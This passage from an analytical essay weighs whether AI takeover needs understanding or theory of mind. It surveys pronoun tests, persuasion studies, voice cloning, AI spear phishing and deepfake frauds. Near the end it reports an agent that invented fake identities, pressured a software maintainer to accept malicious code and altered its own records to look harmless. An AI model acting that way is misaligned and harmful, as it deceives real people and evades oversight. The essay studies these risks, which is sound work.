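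**Other languages and long documents.** Translating a schema can reveal the answer or make the question harder. In German, a shovel is feminine and a rake is masculine. To translate "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made", a program has to work out which tool "it" is before it can choose the German pronoun. Kocijan and colleagues report that translation systems tested in 2021 did badly at this. A 2025 contest in several languages required systems to find every expression in a text that refers to the same person or thing. In Hartmann's account, specialised systems clearly beat language models. One team found that its model seemed to stop following the task entirely when the input got too long, and that it took about a day and a half to process data that a conventional system processed in 16 minutes.

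In the doctoral thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) compared many tests of this kind and found that they rank the same systems differently. Language models had improved on older systems for some kinds of text and reference, but they often failed after slight changes of context that would not trouble a person. A high score on schemas is therefore weak evidence that a system can resolve pronouns in general.

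### Pronouns with no right answer

"Anna told Susan to look out the window. She saw that the rain had stopped." "She" could be either woman, and a careful reader would say so or ask. In *Correct-Detect*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,930 sentences, about half of them clear and half ambiguous in this way.

When the researchers asked only who "she" was, GPT-4o got 88% of the clear sentences right but flagged only 23% of the ambiguous ones. Llama 3.1 got 90% and flagged 4%. So the researchers tried prompts that mentioned possible ambiguity. With one of these, GPT-4o flagged nearly every ambiguous sentence, but it also labeled almost all the clear ones ambiguous and got only 5% of them right. At its best balance, it got 83% of the ambiguous sentences and 42% of the clear ones right. OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem in writing before answering, showed the same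 trade-off.

People managed 78% and 77%. This comparison favors the people, because they answered on a five-point scale, where "probably Anna" counted as correct for a clear sentence and as noticing the ambiguity for an unclear one. The models given the new prompts had to give a name or declare the sentence ambiguous. When Shore and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the five-point scale, it got 80% of the clear sentences right, slightly more than the people did. But its answers hardly changed when the sentences became ambiguous, while the people's changed a lot. That comparison is fair, since both used the same scale.

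Both models also did worse with women's names and pronouns than with men's. Under the strictest scoring, GPT-4o got 52% of the sentences about men right and 35% of those about women. The gap for people was less than four points. The sex of the characters doesn't affect the correct answer, so the models' gap seems to come from the statistics of their training text.

All of this concerns models that were no longer the best by 2026, but newer models seem to guess too. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested newer models on ambiguous requests, which differ from pronouns but call for the same caution. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tended to answer at once on an assumption that was often wrong, although they could have asked the user to clarify.

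Models resolve some references better when they have time to reason. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) describes a test built around the word "previous". A patient has gone from 15 mg of a drug to 20 mg, and a draft plan now raises the dose to 25 mg, with instructions to return to the "previous" dose if there are side effects. The right answer is 20 mg, but the patient's form has a box labelled "Previous Dose" that contains 15 mg. The model had to judge whether a reviewer's criticism of the plan was sound. With no reasoning time, GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, so something was systematically misleading it. With the most reasoning time, it scored 0.942, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 0.94 throughout. The test has only ten basic scenarios, so these scores may not carry over to others. When the models erred, they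 tended to rely on surface cues, as the sports car shortcut does.

### Do the machines understand?

Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine that a machine trained only on text cannot understand language, because doing so requires understanding the world. To understand the sentence about the sports car, a reader has to know that vehicles are objects in space and that their drivers have goals. She thinks people build this knowledge on a basic grasp of space and time that may be innate, and that writers seldom state it because their readers already have it.

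Kocijan and colleagues reach a similar view from the history of their own test. They wanted it to be easy for people, easy to mark and an adequate test of common sense, and they conclude that it achieved only the first two. They think their mistake was to assume that machines would need common sense to resolve pronouns because people use it. A model that gets the trophy sentence right may therefore be no help with loading a van. They also mention collections that test whether models can pick the correct explanation for an answer. At the time, models that resolved the pronoun often couldn't. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks that did not address the problem of understanding.

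A reader worried about takeover can accept all of this and reply that it makes no difference, because the risk depends on whether the system reliably gets things right, by whatever means. A persuasive letter can sway an official even if its author lacks a concept of space.

I think this reply is correct, but it depends heavily on the word "reliably". Shortcuts matter in practice because they fail in unusual cases, such as the mail truck that overtakes the sports car, and an attempt to take power would be full of them. Small error rates also add up. If a plan depended on twenty readings, each 94.5% likely to be right, and nobody could correct a mistake, all twenty would be right only about 32% of the time. The best person in Hartmann's study would manage about 42%. People get by because they notice when something is unclear and ask, which the models tested so far have done poorly. This is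 a practical weakness that developers may be able to fix. Shore and colleagues suspect it comes from training that rewards a confident guess over an admission of doubt, and they expect rapid progress if that changes.

The takeover argument has a problem on either view. Its fourth premise no longer applies to the leading models. A defender can agree with Mitchell that these models still lack understanding. But if a machine can read and answer people well without understanding in her sense, then communication doesn't require that kind of understanding, and the third premise is false.

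A defender could still rely on the other half of that premise, theory of mind. Pronoun scores are of little use here because, according to Kocijan and colleagues, only one of the original schemas depends on what a person knows about someone else's beliefs.

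## Does influencing people require theory of mind?

The takeover argument also treats theory of mind as essential. Psychologists have tested it in children since the 1980s, often with stories about a character who is mistaken about something, and language models now do well on many of those stories. Models can also change people's minds in conversation more than champion debaters can. But the most direct experiment on how theory of mind relates to persuasion suggests that a model can persuade people without working out what they know or care about.

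### Where will Sally look?

In the *false-belief task*, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box. The test-taker is asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because she doesn't know about the move. Answering correctly seems to show that the test-taker can separate what Sally believes from what is true.

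*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person can pass the Sally-Anne test by using the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them. Anyone who follows this rule will answer "the basket", even without knowing what a belief is or how Sally's belief and her wish to have the marble together lead her to look there. The person taking the test also only watches, and never has to do anything about Sally's belief, such as correct it.

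The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed the classic tests although nobody had trained them to. He considered theory of mind a by-product of learning language. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers soon contested the strong form of this claim. When Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories, the models' answers became unreliable. If the box is made of glass, for example, a person will realise that Sally can see the marble as soon as she walks in, but a system that has learned how the story usually goes will still answer that she will look in the basket.

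Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with people on a wider set of tests, including one on recognising when someone has broken a social norm. This makes it harder to do well just by knowing one familiar story. But Moore and colleagues object that such tests still mostly measure the ability to judge a situation from the outside, and that influencing someone requires more.

### Knowing what someone thinks and acting on it

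*Agentic Large Language Models* compares the models' theory of mind to that of a player who correctly predicts that an opponent will play rock, then plays scissors anyway. Two of the newest tests check for this failure by making the model act.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) have the model act within a story to achieve a goal, such as making Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box. The model can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. To achieve this goal, it has to let Sally see the marble in the basket, send her out, and then move the marble to the box. Harder goals combine up to three such beliefs, or require one character to hold a belief about what another believes. For every goal, the researchers also wrote an ordinary version in which the model reads a finished story and answers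 questions about it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly for 370 of the 440 goals that involved a false belief, but it brought about the beliefs for only 148. Its ability to describe what characters would think was a poor guide to whether it could make them think it. GPT-5 showed no such gap. It answered all the questions correctly for 338 goals and brought about the beliefs for 350, though often not for the same goals. It got at least one question wrong for 102 goals, and it still carried out the plan for 74 of those.

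GPT-5 was the only model to do better than the forty human participants, who were online volunteers who had passed two easy screening tasks. The volunteers' results varied less from one setting to another than GPT-5's did. The characters in this test are also unusually easy to manage, because they go wherever the model sends them, never act on their own, and don't have to be questioned for the model to learn what it needs about them.

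Cooperation requires a different skill, keeping track of what a partner doesn't know. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each model played someone with a particular profession. In a made-up example, one player is a chef, the other is a carpenter, and the words are "oven", "saw", "apron" and "music".

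- If both know the other's profession, they should meet at "apron", which suits either of them.
- If only the chef knows who the partner is, and both are aware of this, they should choose "saw". The carpenter has no reason to think of ovens, so the chef has to give way.
- If neither knows, a word tied to one trade would be an arbitrary choice, so they should settle on "music".

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. It struggled in the third unless prompted to think about what its partner knew. Most of the other thirteen models succeeded in only about 20–30% of games in the second situation and did even worse in the third. A common mistake was treating private knowledge as though the partner shared it.

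These other models were mostly small, so the test provides little evidence about Gemini's main rivals. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and graded the models' reasoning, which may have helped it. Still, errors of this kind would matter to anyone trying to coordinate with people who each know only part of a plan.

### A game of telling some facts and withholding others

A persuader usually has to find out what the other person thinks and then change it. Moore and colleagues give the example of talking someone into a vegan diet, where it helps to know whether that person cares about animals or the environment and how much time they spend cooking. *Planning theory of mind* means using a causal model of another person's beliefs and wishes to plan how to change them in conversation. Moore and colleagues built a game to test for it.

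A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, A, B and C, and the persuader wants the target to choose A. In one scenario, the proposals are policies on language models, and each may raise, lower or leave unchanged the speed of development, safety and public trust. The persuader knows all nine facts about these effects, but the target knows only five and has its own likes and dislikes.

In Moore and colleagues' example, the target wants more speed, safety and trust. It doesn't know that proposal A increases speed, that C reduces safety, or that B increases both speed and trust. Each proposal gains one point for every effect the target likes and loses one for every effect it dislikes. For the game to work as they describe, the five facts the target starts with must put C exactly one point ahead of A and B. The totals below set A and B at zero.

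| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie, it keeps its earlier choice) |
| Also that C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B increases speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by disclosing exactly two of the missing facts and withholding the other two. It cannot win just by praising A or by telling the target everything.

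In half the games, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the other half, this information is hidden and the persuader has to ask for it. The hidden version is the real test of planning theory of mind, because the persuader must realise what it needs to know, find it out, and work out which facts will persuade the target.

A persuader that names facts at random will rarely win. Suppose it makes six random picks from the nine facts, with repeats allowed. The chance that it never mentions either of the damaging facts about B is (7/9)⁶, or 22%. If it avoids them, the chance that both useful facts come up is 1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶, or 34%. Its overall chance of winning is therefore 7.5%, and no other number of picks gives a better chance.

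### The rational bot

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest score. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and rhetoric could not change its choice. Moore and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 against the bot and compared its results with those of 124 people. Later experiments replaced the bot with human targets.

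| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 won | People won | Games (o3 / people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | about 200 each |
| Rational bot | Shown | 65% | 22% | about 200 each |
| People playing assigned roles | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 43 / 44 |
| People playing assigned roles | Shown | 66% | 35% | 35 / 62 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 23 / 57 |
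| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% | 18 / 48 |

When the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 did no better than disclosing facts at random. When it could see them, it won about two-thirds of its games and easily outperformed the human players. So o3 could work out which facts would change the bot's choice once it had that information, but it failed to obtain the information itself.

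The conversations are consistent with this. In the hidden games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about the bot's knowledge or values and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. The right number to disclose was two. In one published conversation, o3 spent three messages promoting a proposal because it would speed up development and raise public trust. It didn't ask how the bot felt about these effects until the fourth message, and the bot turned out to dislike both. o3 then claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was about three times as large as the others, although the game doesn't specify the size of any effect.

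People weren't good at the game either. They lost most of the time, and seeing the bot's values didn't help them. The human results come from the team's earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), in which some people never won in five attempts while others won every time. In the same paper, an older model, o1-preview, showed the same pattern as o3. It didn't do significantly better than chance when the bot's states were hidden, but it won 78% of games when it could see them.

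Failing to beat the bot doesn't prove that o3 has no planning theory of mind. Moore and colleagues list other possible causes, including trouble with planning over several steps or with keeping track of who knows what. A model trained mostly on cooperative conversation may also do badly with a partner that never volunteers anything. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each message disclosed a fact or asked a question. A person who checked 74 messages found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that contained a disclosure. A missed disclosure could make a persuader lose the game, though GPT-4o judged the people's messages too.

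### Persuading people instead

The second experiment replaced the bot with people, who were assigned likes and dislikes and earned a dollar each time they chose the best proposal by those standards. o3's win rate in hidden games rose from 6% to 51%, though it asked only about 0.4 questions per game.

When persuaders could see the targets' states, o3's lead over human persuaders, 66% to 35%, was statistically significant. Its lead in the hidden games, 51% to 34%, wasn't, but even a tie there would be a large change from the first experiment, where people won nearly five times as often as o3.

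To find out why, Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after each of these conversations. It would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of o3's hidden games and 2% of the human persuaders'. So nearly all of this persuasion, by both o3 and people, worked in some way other than the one the first experiment was designed to measure.

The targets almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the bot's choice would have been, which suggests that o3 had not fooled them. In 61% of games they chose what the bot would have chosen, in 20% something equally good, and in 19% something better. Part of the explanation is that the bot stuck to its earlier choice whenever two proposals scored the same, while a person could go along with the persuader and lose nothing. People also volunteered what they knew and wanted, so o3 didn't have to find this out, which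 was the task it did worst.

In the third experiment, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Persuaders could now win by changing what a target cared about as well as what they knew. o3 won 43% of its hidden games and people won 37% of theirs, which is not a significant difference. When persuaders could see the survey answers, o3 won 94% and people won 54%.

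Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 won over these people by flooding them with information, but their own analysis gives this little support. Neither experiment with human targets found a significant link between the number of facts disclosed and success, and in the role-play games longer messages were associated with less success. However, the count covers only the nine facts in the game, and o3 supplied many more. For example, it told one participant that a tidal energy scheme would pay 2% of its revenue to the local town and raise coastal incomes by 12% in five years, though neither claim appears in the scenario's description.

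### How far to trust the result

The experiments with human targets are small, largely because the researchers discarded so many games. They kept a game only if the target's first choice, before any conversation, fitted the target's values. This removed half of the completed role-play games. In the third experiment it removed 75% of o3's completed games and 49% of the human persuaders'. That left o3 with only 18 games in one condition, and it won 17 of them, which is the 94% success rate.

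Targets made their first choice before o3 had written anything, so o3 can't have caused the exclusions, but the targets who remained may not be typical. Moore and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the excluded games put back. The jump in o3's success from 43% to 94% was no longer significant, so it would be unwise to read much into it, but o3's lead over human persuaders in the hidden games became significant. With or without the excluded games, o3 persuaded human targets far more often than chance, and human persuaders never significantly outdid it.

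The bot experiment also used an older model, o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with a newer one. In the closest test, by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 beat people at using actions to produce beliefs, so it is risky to assume that current models share o3's weakness. But that test leaves out the step at which o3 failed, getting information from someone who will give it only when asked.

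The experiments do show that success at persuasion is poor evidence of theory of mind. This counts against the takeover argument's third premise in its broad form, since o3 influenced people without passing the test meant to show whether it was modelling them. The premise could still hold for people who behave more like the bot.

### What makes models persuasive

Larger trials had similar results. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and others published experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), these experiments showed that a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how rich its answers were in facts, that model size was not a main factor, and that tailoring messages to the individual added little. Lin and others likewise found that chatbots influenced voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant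 facts and evidence.

The evidence on tailoring is mixed. Matz and others found in 2024 that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. If tailoring matters that much, an AI has more to gain from knowing its audience than the 2025 experiments suggest.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested models against the best human persuaders they could recruit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a machine. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and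 GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

The next table gives the average shift in points, compared with people who had chatted to a model about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
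| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from the second experiment alone. Measured in the same way, the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0.)

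None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI's average. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, and the closer they came to matching the AI, the more they earned for each conversation. Coaching led them to make 54% more factual claims but didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they shifted opinion.

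This is good but not conclusive evidence for volume. The limits changed both the length and the speed of the messages, so they don't isolate the effect of the claims. And a correlation across 13 averages can look very strong even when individual conversations vary a lot.

The claims didn't have to be true to be persuasive. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could also barely tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely related to whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up".

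In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, on their partner's values, or on open questions and listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied on facts. This wasn't a controlled test, because the persuaders chose their own methods, and they may not have described them accurately. But there is no sign in these results that attending to the other person was more persuasive than providing a lot of information. The study also doesn't show how persuasive an AI could be if it did both, because the AI was instructed to provide information.

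### From opinions to actions

A takeover would need people to act, and agreeing with a statement is much easier than acting on it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a fourth experiment, in which participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had already raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

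This time the AI was told to explain what a donation would achieve. Participants rated it above the canvassers on every quality the researchers asked about, including empathy. The researchers note that this may be partly because being convinced made participants view the AI more favorably overall.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. Of the roughly 4,000 participants in the first three experiments, 2,782 rated the proposals once more, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

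It is impressive that fifteen minutes of text had any effect ten months later, but such an effect would be a weak basis for power over anyone. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to a stranger, with at most a pound at stake and nobody arguing the other side.

### Why lasting cooperation is harder

Influence sometimes needs to last only briefly. A voter has to agree with a campaign only until polling day, and an official has to be convinced only once to approve something risky. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems as possible targets, and an auditor who approves a dangerous system may be unable to reverse the decision later. In these cases, persuasion by volume of facts could be enough, provided the target reads the messages and has no time to check them.

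Keeping someone's cooperation is a different problem. An AI might depend on an engineer to keep a data centre running against the government's wishes. The engineer would have to keep helping for months while colleagues, relatives and the police argued against doing so. The AI would have to notice when the engineer began to have doubts and work out what caused them. If it had several accomplices, it would also have to remember what each one knew, so that a message to one didn't alarm another. This resembles the hidden version of Moore and colleagues' game, where a badly chosen fact loses the target, and the word game in which most models confused their own knowledge with their partner's.

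None of the experiments tests anything like this. Psychologists distinguish between people who weigh an argument carefully and people who go by surface cues, such as how confident or well informed a speaker seems. Moore and colleagues expect humans to persuade careful listeners better than a model like o3 would, because humans can fit the argument to the listener. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it with these models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI still led among people who already knew more about the issue, though by slightly less (5.4 points compared with 7.0).

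The bot is also an imperfect stand-in for a wary official. It is harder to persuade than a real person, because flattery, fear and friendship have no effect on it. But it is easier to question, because it answers everything truthfully, while an official who suspects manipulation may lie or end the conversation. A persuader that can't get useful information out of the bot might do worse against such an official, or might find an emotional approach that wouldn't work on the bot.

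Repeated contact might also make up for a weak model of the listener. An AI can talk to the same person every day, but Hackenburg and colleagues say it's unknown whether further conversations would preserve or strengthen the effect. Each conversation also gives people another chance to volunteer what they know and want, as o3's human targets did.

Hackenburg and colleagues caution that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to convince, so an AI's advantage over other strangers may not extend to friends, doctors or coworkers whom the listener already trusts. An AI could try to earn that trust over months, or it could impersonate someone who already has it.

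## Could cloned voices, forged emails and fake images be enough?

*Impersonation* is getting people to act by posing as someone they already trust. This removes most of the need for persuasion. An employee already has a reason to follow the finance director's instructions, and only has to believe that an instruction comes from her. People usually judge this by a face, a voice or an email address. Software can copy all of these without understanding what the instruction means or what the employee is thinking.

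This makes impersonation the most promising way to influence people without understanding them. But somebody still has to decide whose voice to copy, whom to call and what to ask for, and those decisions may take a lot of understanding.

### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

A cloned voice has to sound both human and like the right person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested the two separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings each.

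In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some clips might be artificial. The median listener answered "same person" for every pair of real clips from one speaker, 83% of the pairs containing a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, and 11% of the pairs from two different people with similar voices. In the second test, another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or artificial. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, so clones might be easier to detect in a long phone call than in these clips, which averaged about five seconds.

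In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found even less difference between cloned and real voices. Their listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human in the first experiment, and 70% and 72% in the second. They were much better at spotting voices that ElevenLabs had invented rather than copied, labelling only about 40% of those as human. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made the real voices harder to recognise as human.

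The largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used an online game to collect 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players, who heard real voices and fakes from 138 systems. Players caught 71% of the fakes overall, but only 61% of those from commercial services. In a similar game in 2021, players caught 73% of the fakes. The share of real voices that players accepted as real fell more, from 73% in 2021 to 64% in the newer game.

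On these figures, human hearing is a poor defence. Suppose one in a hundred calls to a company uses a cloned voice, and its staff do as well as these players. Out of 10,000 calls, they would catch 71 of the 100 fakes but also distrust about 3,550 of the 9,900 real ones. About 98% of their suspicions would be wrong, so they would soon learn to ignore them.

Knowing the speaker may not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. In another small study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard the openings of scam calls and got 37.5% right, which is worse than guessing. Those clips used only two human speakers and two artificial voices, though, so the result may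 reflect peculiarities of those four voices.

Most of these experiments asked people to listen for fakes, which victims of fraud have no particular reason to do. But a victim can notice that a request is strange and phone the supposed caller back, and participants in these studies could do neither.

### Emails written for one reader

*Phishing* emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *Spear phishing* does this with a message tailored to its recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that automates the whole process. GPT-4o searched the web and wrote a profile of each target's projects, interests and collaborators, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the targets.

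The researchers recruited 101 people at and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and divided them into four groups.

| Email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and personalised by AI | 54% |
| The same, with human help | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54% figures could be off by nearly 20 points in either direction, and the tie between AI and experts may be due to chance. People expecting marketing are probably also more likely than usual to click a link, and clicking is a much smaller step than handing over a password.

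The human experts sent their whole group the same email, supposedly from a researcher at a well-known university, inviting them to join a research project. Writing it required knowing only that the recipients were students or researchers, yet emails based on individual profiles had no measurable advantage over it in this trial.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a much larger trial, found that personalised emails work better than generic ones. The software started with only an email address and looked for public information about its owner. The participants were 7,741 employees of a German university, TU Braunschweig, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). The security firm Phishing Tackle reports that the personalised messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost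 about three US cents each. At that price, a forger could write to all 7,741 employees for about $230.

These trials give only limited support to the idea that crude imitation is enough. To find a research project on a web page and build a believable invitation around it, a program needs the command of language that the 2016 pronoun contestants lacked. The message that called for the least knowledge of its readers, the ordinary scam email, got 12%. (A forger who can send a million of them may be content with that.)

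Phone fraud is harder to automate, because the victim answers back. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in vishing, or phishing by voice. AI callers rang volunteers who were playing a company's staff and were supposed to protect sensitive information. The volunteers didn't know that the callers were machines, and the paper reports that the callers extracted the information "at substantial rates". But real employees have more to lose than volunteers in an experiment.

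### How the Arup fraud worked

In January 2024, fraudsters took HK$200 million from the engineering firm Arup by impersonating its chief financial officer with *deepfakes*, realistic fake audio or video made with AI.

According to the South China Morning Post, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office got a message in the middle of the month that appeared to come from the CFO in Britain and said a secret transaction had to take place. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first, but he put his doubts aside after a video call with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues. Over about a week, he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Dezeen reports that he learned he had been deceived only when he raised the matter with headquarters. The case was reported to the police on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

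News reports put the loss at $25 million to $26 million, all roundings of HK$200 million. At about 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, that is $25.6 million, or an average of $1.7 million per transfer. Reports differ more about the call. Business Insider, relying on what the police told a Hong Kong broadcaster, reports that everyone else on the call was a fake made from publicly available video and audio. The law firm Stewarts mentions only one deepfake, the CFO. The police version is probably more reliable, since the police investigated the case.

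The next table separates what the fraudsters could copy from what they had to know. The right-hand column is inference, because Arup has confirmed little beyond the use of fake voices and images.

| Step | What the fraudsters did | Was imitation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | Approached a member of the finance department | No. They had to know or guess who could send large sums. |
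| Pretext | Called the transaction secret | No. They needed a story that explained the odd request and discouraged the employee from asking colleagues. |
| First message | Wrote as the CFO | Only in part. Copying a name is easy, but the message also had to suit the pretext. |
| Video call | Reproduced the faces and voices of senior staff | Yes for the likenesses, but someone had to decide who should attend and what they should say. |
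| Payment | Had the employee split the money between five local accounts | No. They had to arrange the accounts and give instructions that he could carry out. |

Imitation mattered most when the employee distrusted a written message. The familiar faces on the call seem to have reassured him where a better-argued message might not have. But the fraudsters needed some understanding of how a large firm works to get him onto that call. They may not have needed inside knowledge. Arup said its internal systems were not compromised, and a stranger could learn a lot about who does what in a company from its website and its employees' public profiles.

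The software that produced the faces didn't need to understand any of this, because the fraudsters understood it. Only part of the system had to understand people, as with a planning program that relies on an accomplice for the talking.

### The fake call from President Biden

Impersonating a politician can be even simpler. In the same month, by one estimate, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Barrington and colleagues identify Steven Kramer, a political consultant, as one of the perpetrators. They report that a magician named Paul Carpenter made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, which sold voice cloning for as little as $5 a month.

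The 40-second recording didn't have to answer questions or adjust to how a voter reacted. People supplied all the political knowledge in the scheme, such as which voters to call and when. Even with a deception this simple, its planner, Kramer, didn't stay hidden for long. He later received a $6 million fine and faced two dozen criminal charges.

Later fakes may need less human help. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, Lyu (2025), a computer scientist who studies deepfakes, wrote that a few seconds of audio are now enough to make a convincing voice clone. He expected software to generate all the participants in a video call live, with faces and voices that respond to the victim. But such a call would depend more on understanding than a recording does, because a fake CFO would have to answer the victim's questions.

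### An AI agent that invented its own identities

People planned both the Arup fraud and the Biden call. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a case in which an AI agent had done much of the planning.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

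In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

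This took more than surface imitation, because the agent had to identify whose approval it needed, find a way to pressure that person, and react when the attempt began to look suspicious. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it was persistently pursuing a difficult task, and deception was one of the approaches it found.

The fraudsters who targeted Arup also had an advantage over the agent, because they impersonated a real superior whom the employee was used to obeying. The agent's identities appear to have been invented strangers, whose approval gave the maintainer little reason to accept code that he or she could inspect. With only one case of each kind, we can only guess that this difference explains the two outcomes.

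AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents misbehaved in other runs without that fault. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident is therefore good evidence that a 2026 model can plan a deception, but weak evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 test runs.

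### From one success to lasting power

A forger who approaches many people needs to fool only one of them. Suppose that each of 500 targets has a 1% chance of falling for a message and that their responses are independent. The forger would have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, chance of fooling at least one target, and would fool five on average.

A plan is much more likely to fail when every step depends on the one before. If ten deceptions in a row must all work, and each has a 50% chance, the whole plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰). For the plan to have an even chance, each deception would have to work 93% of the time.

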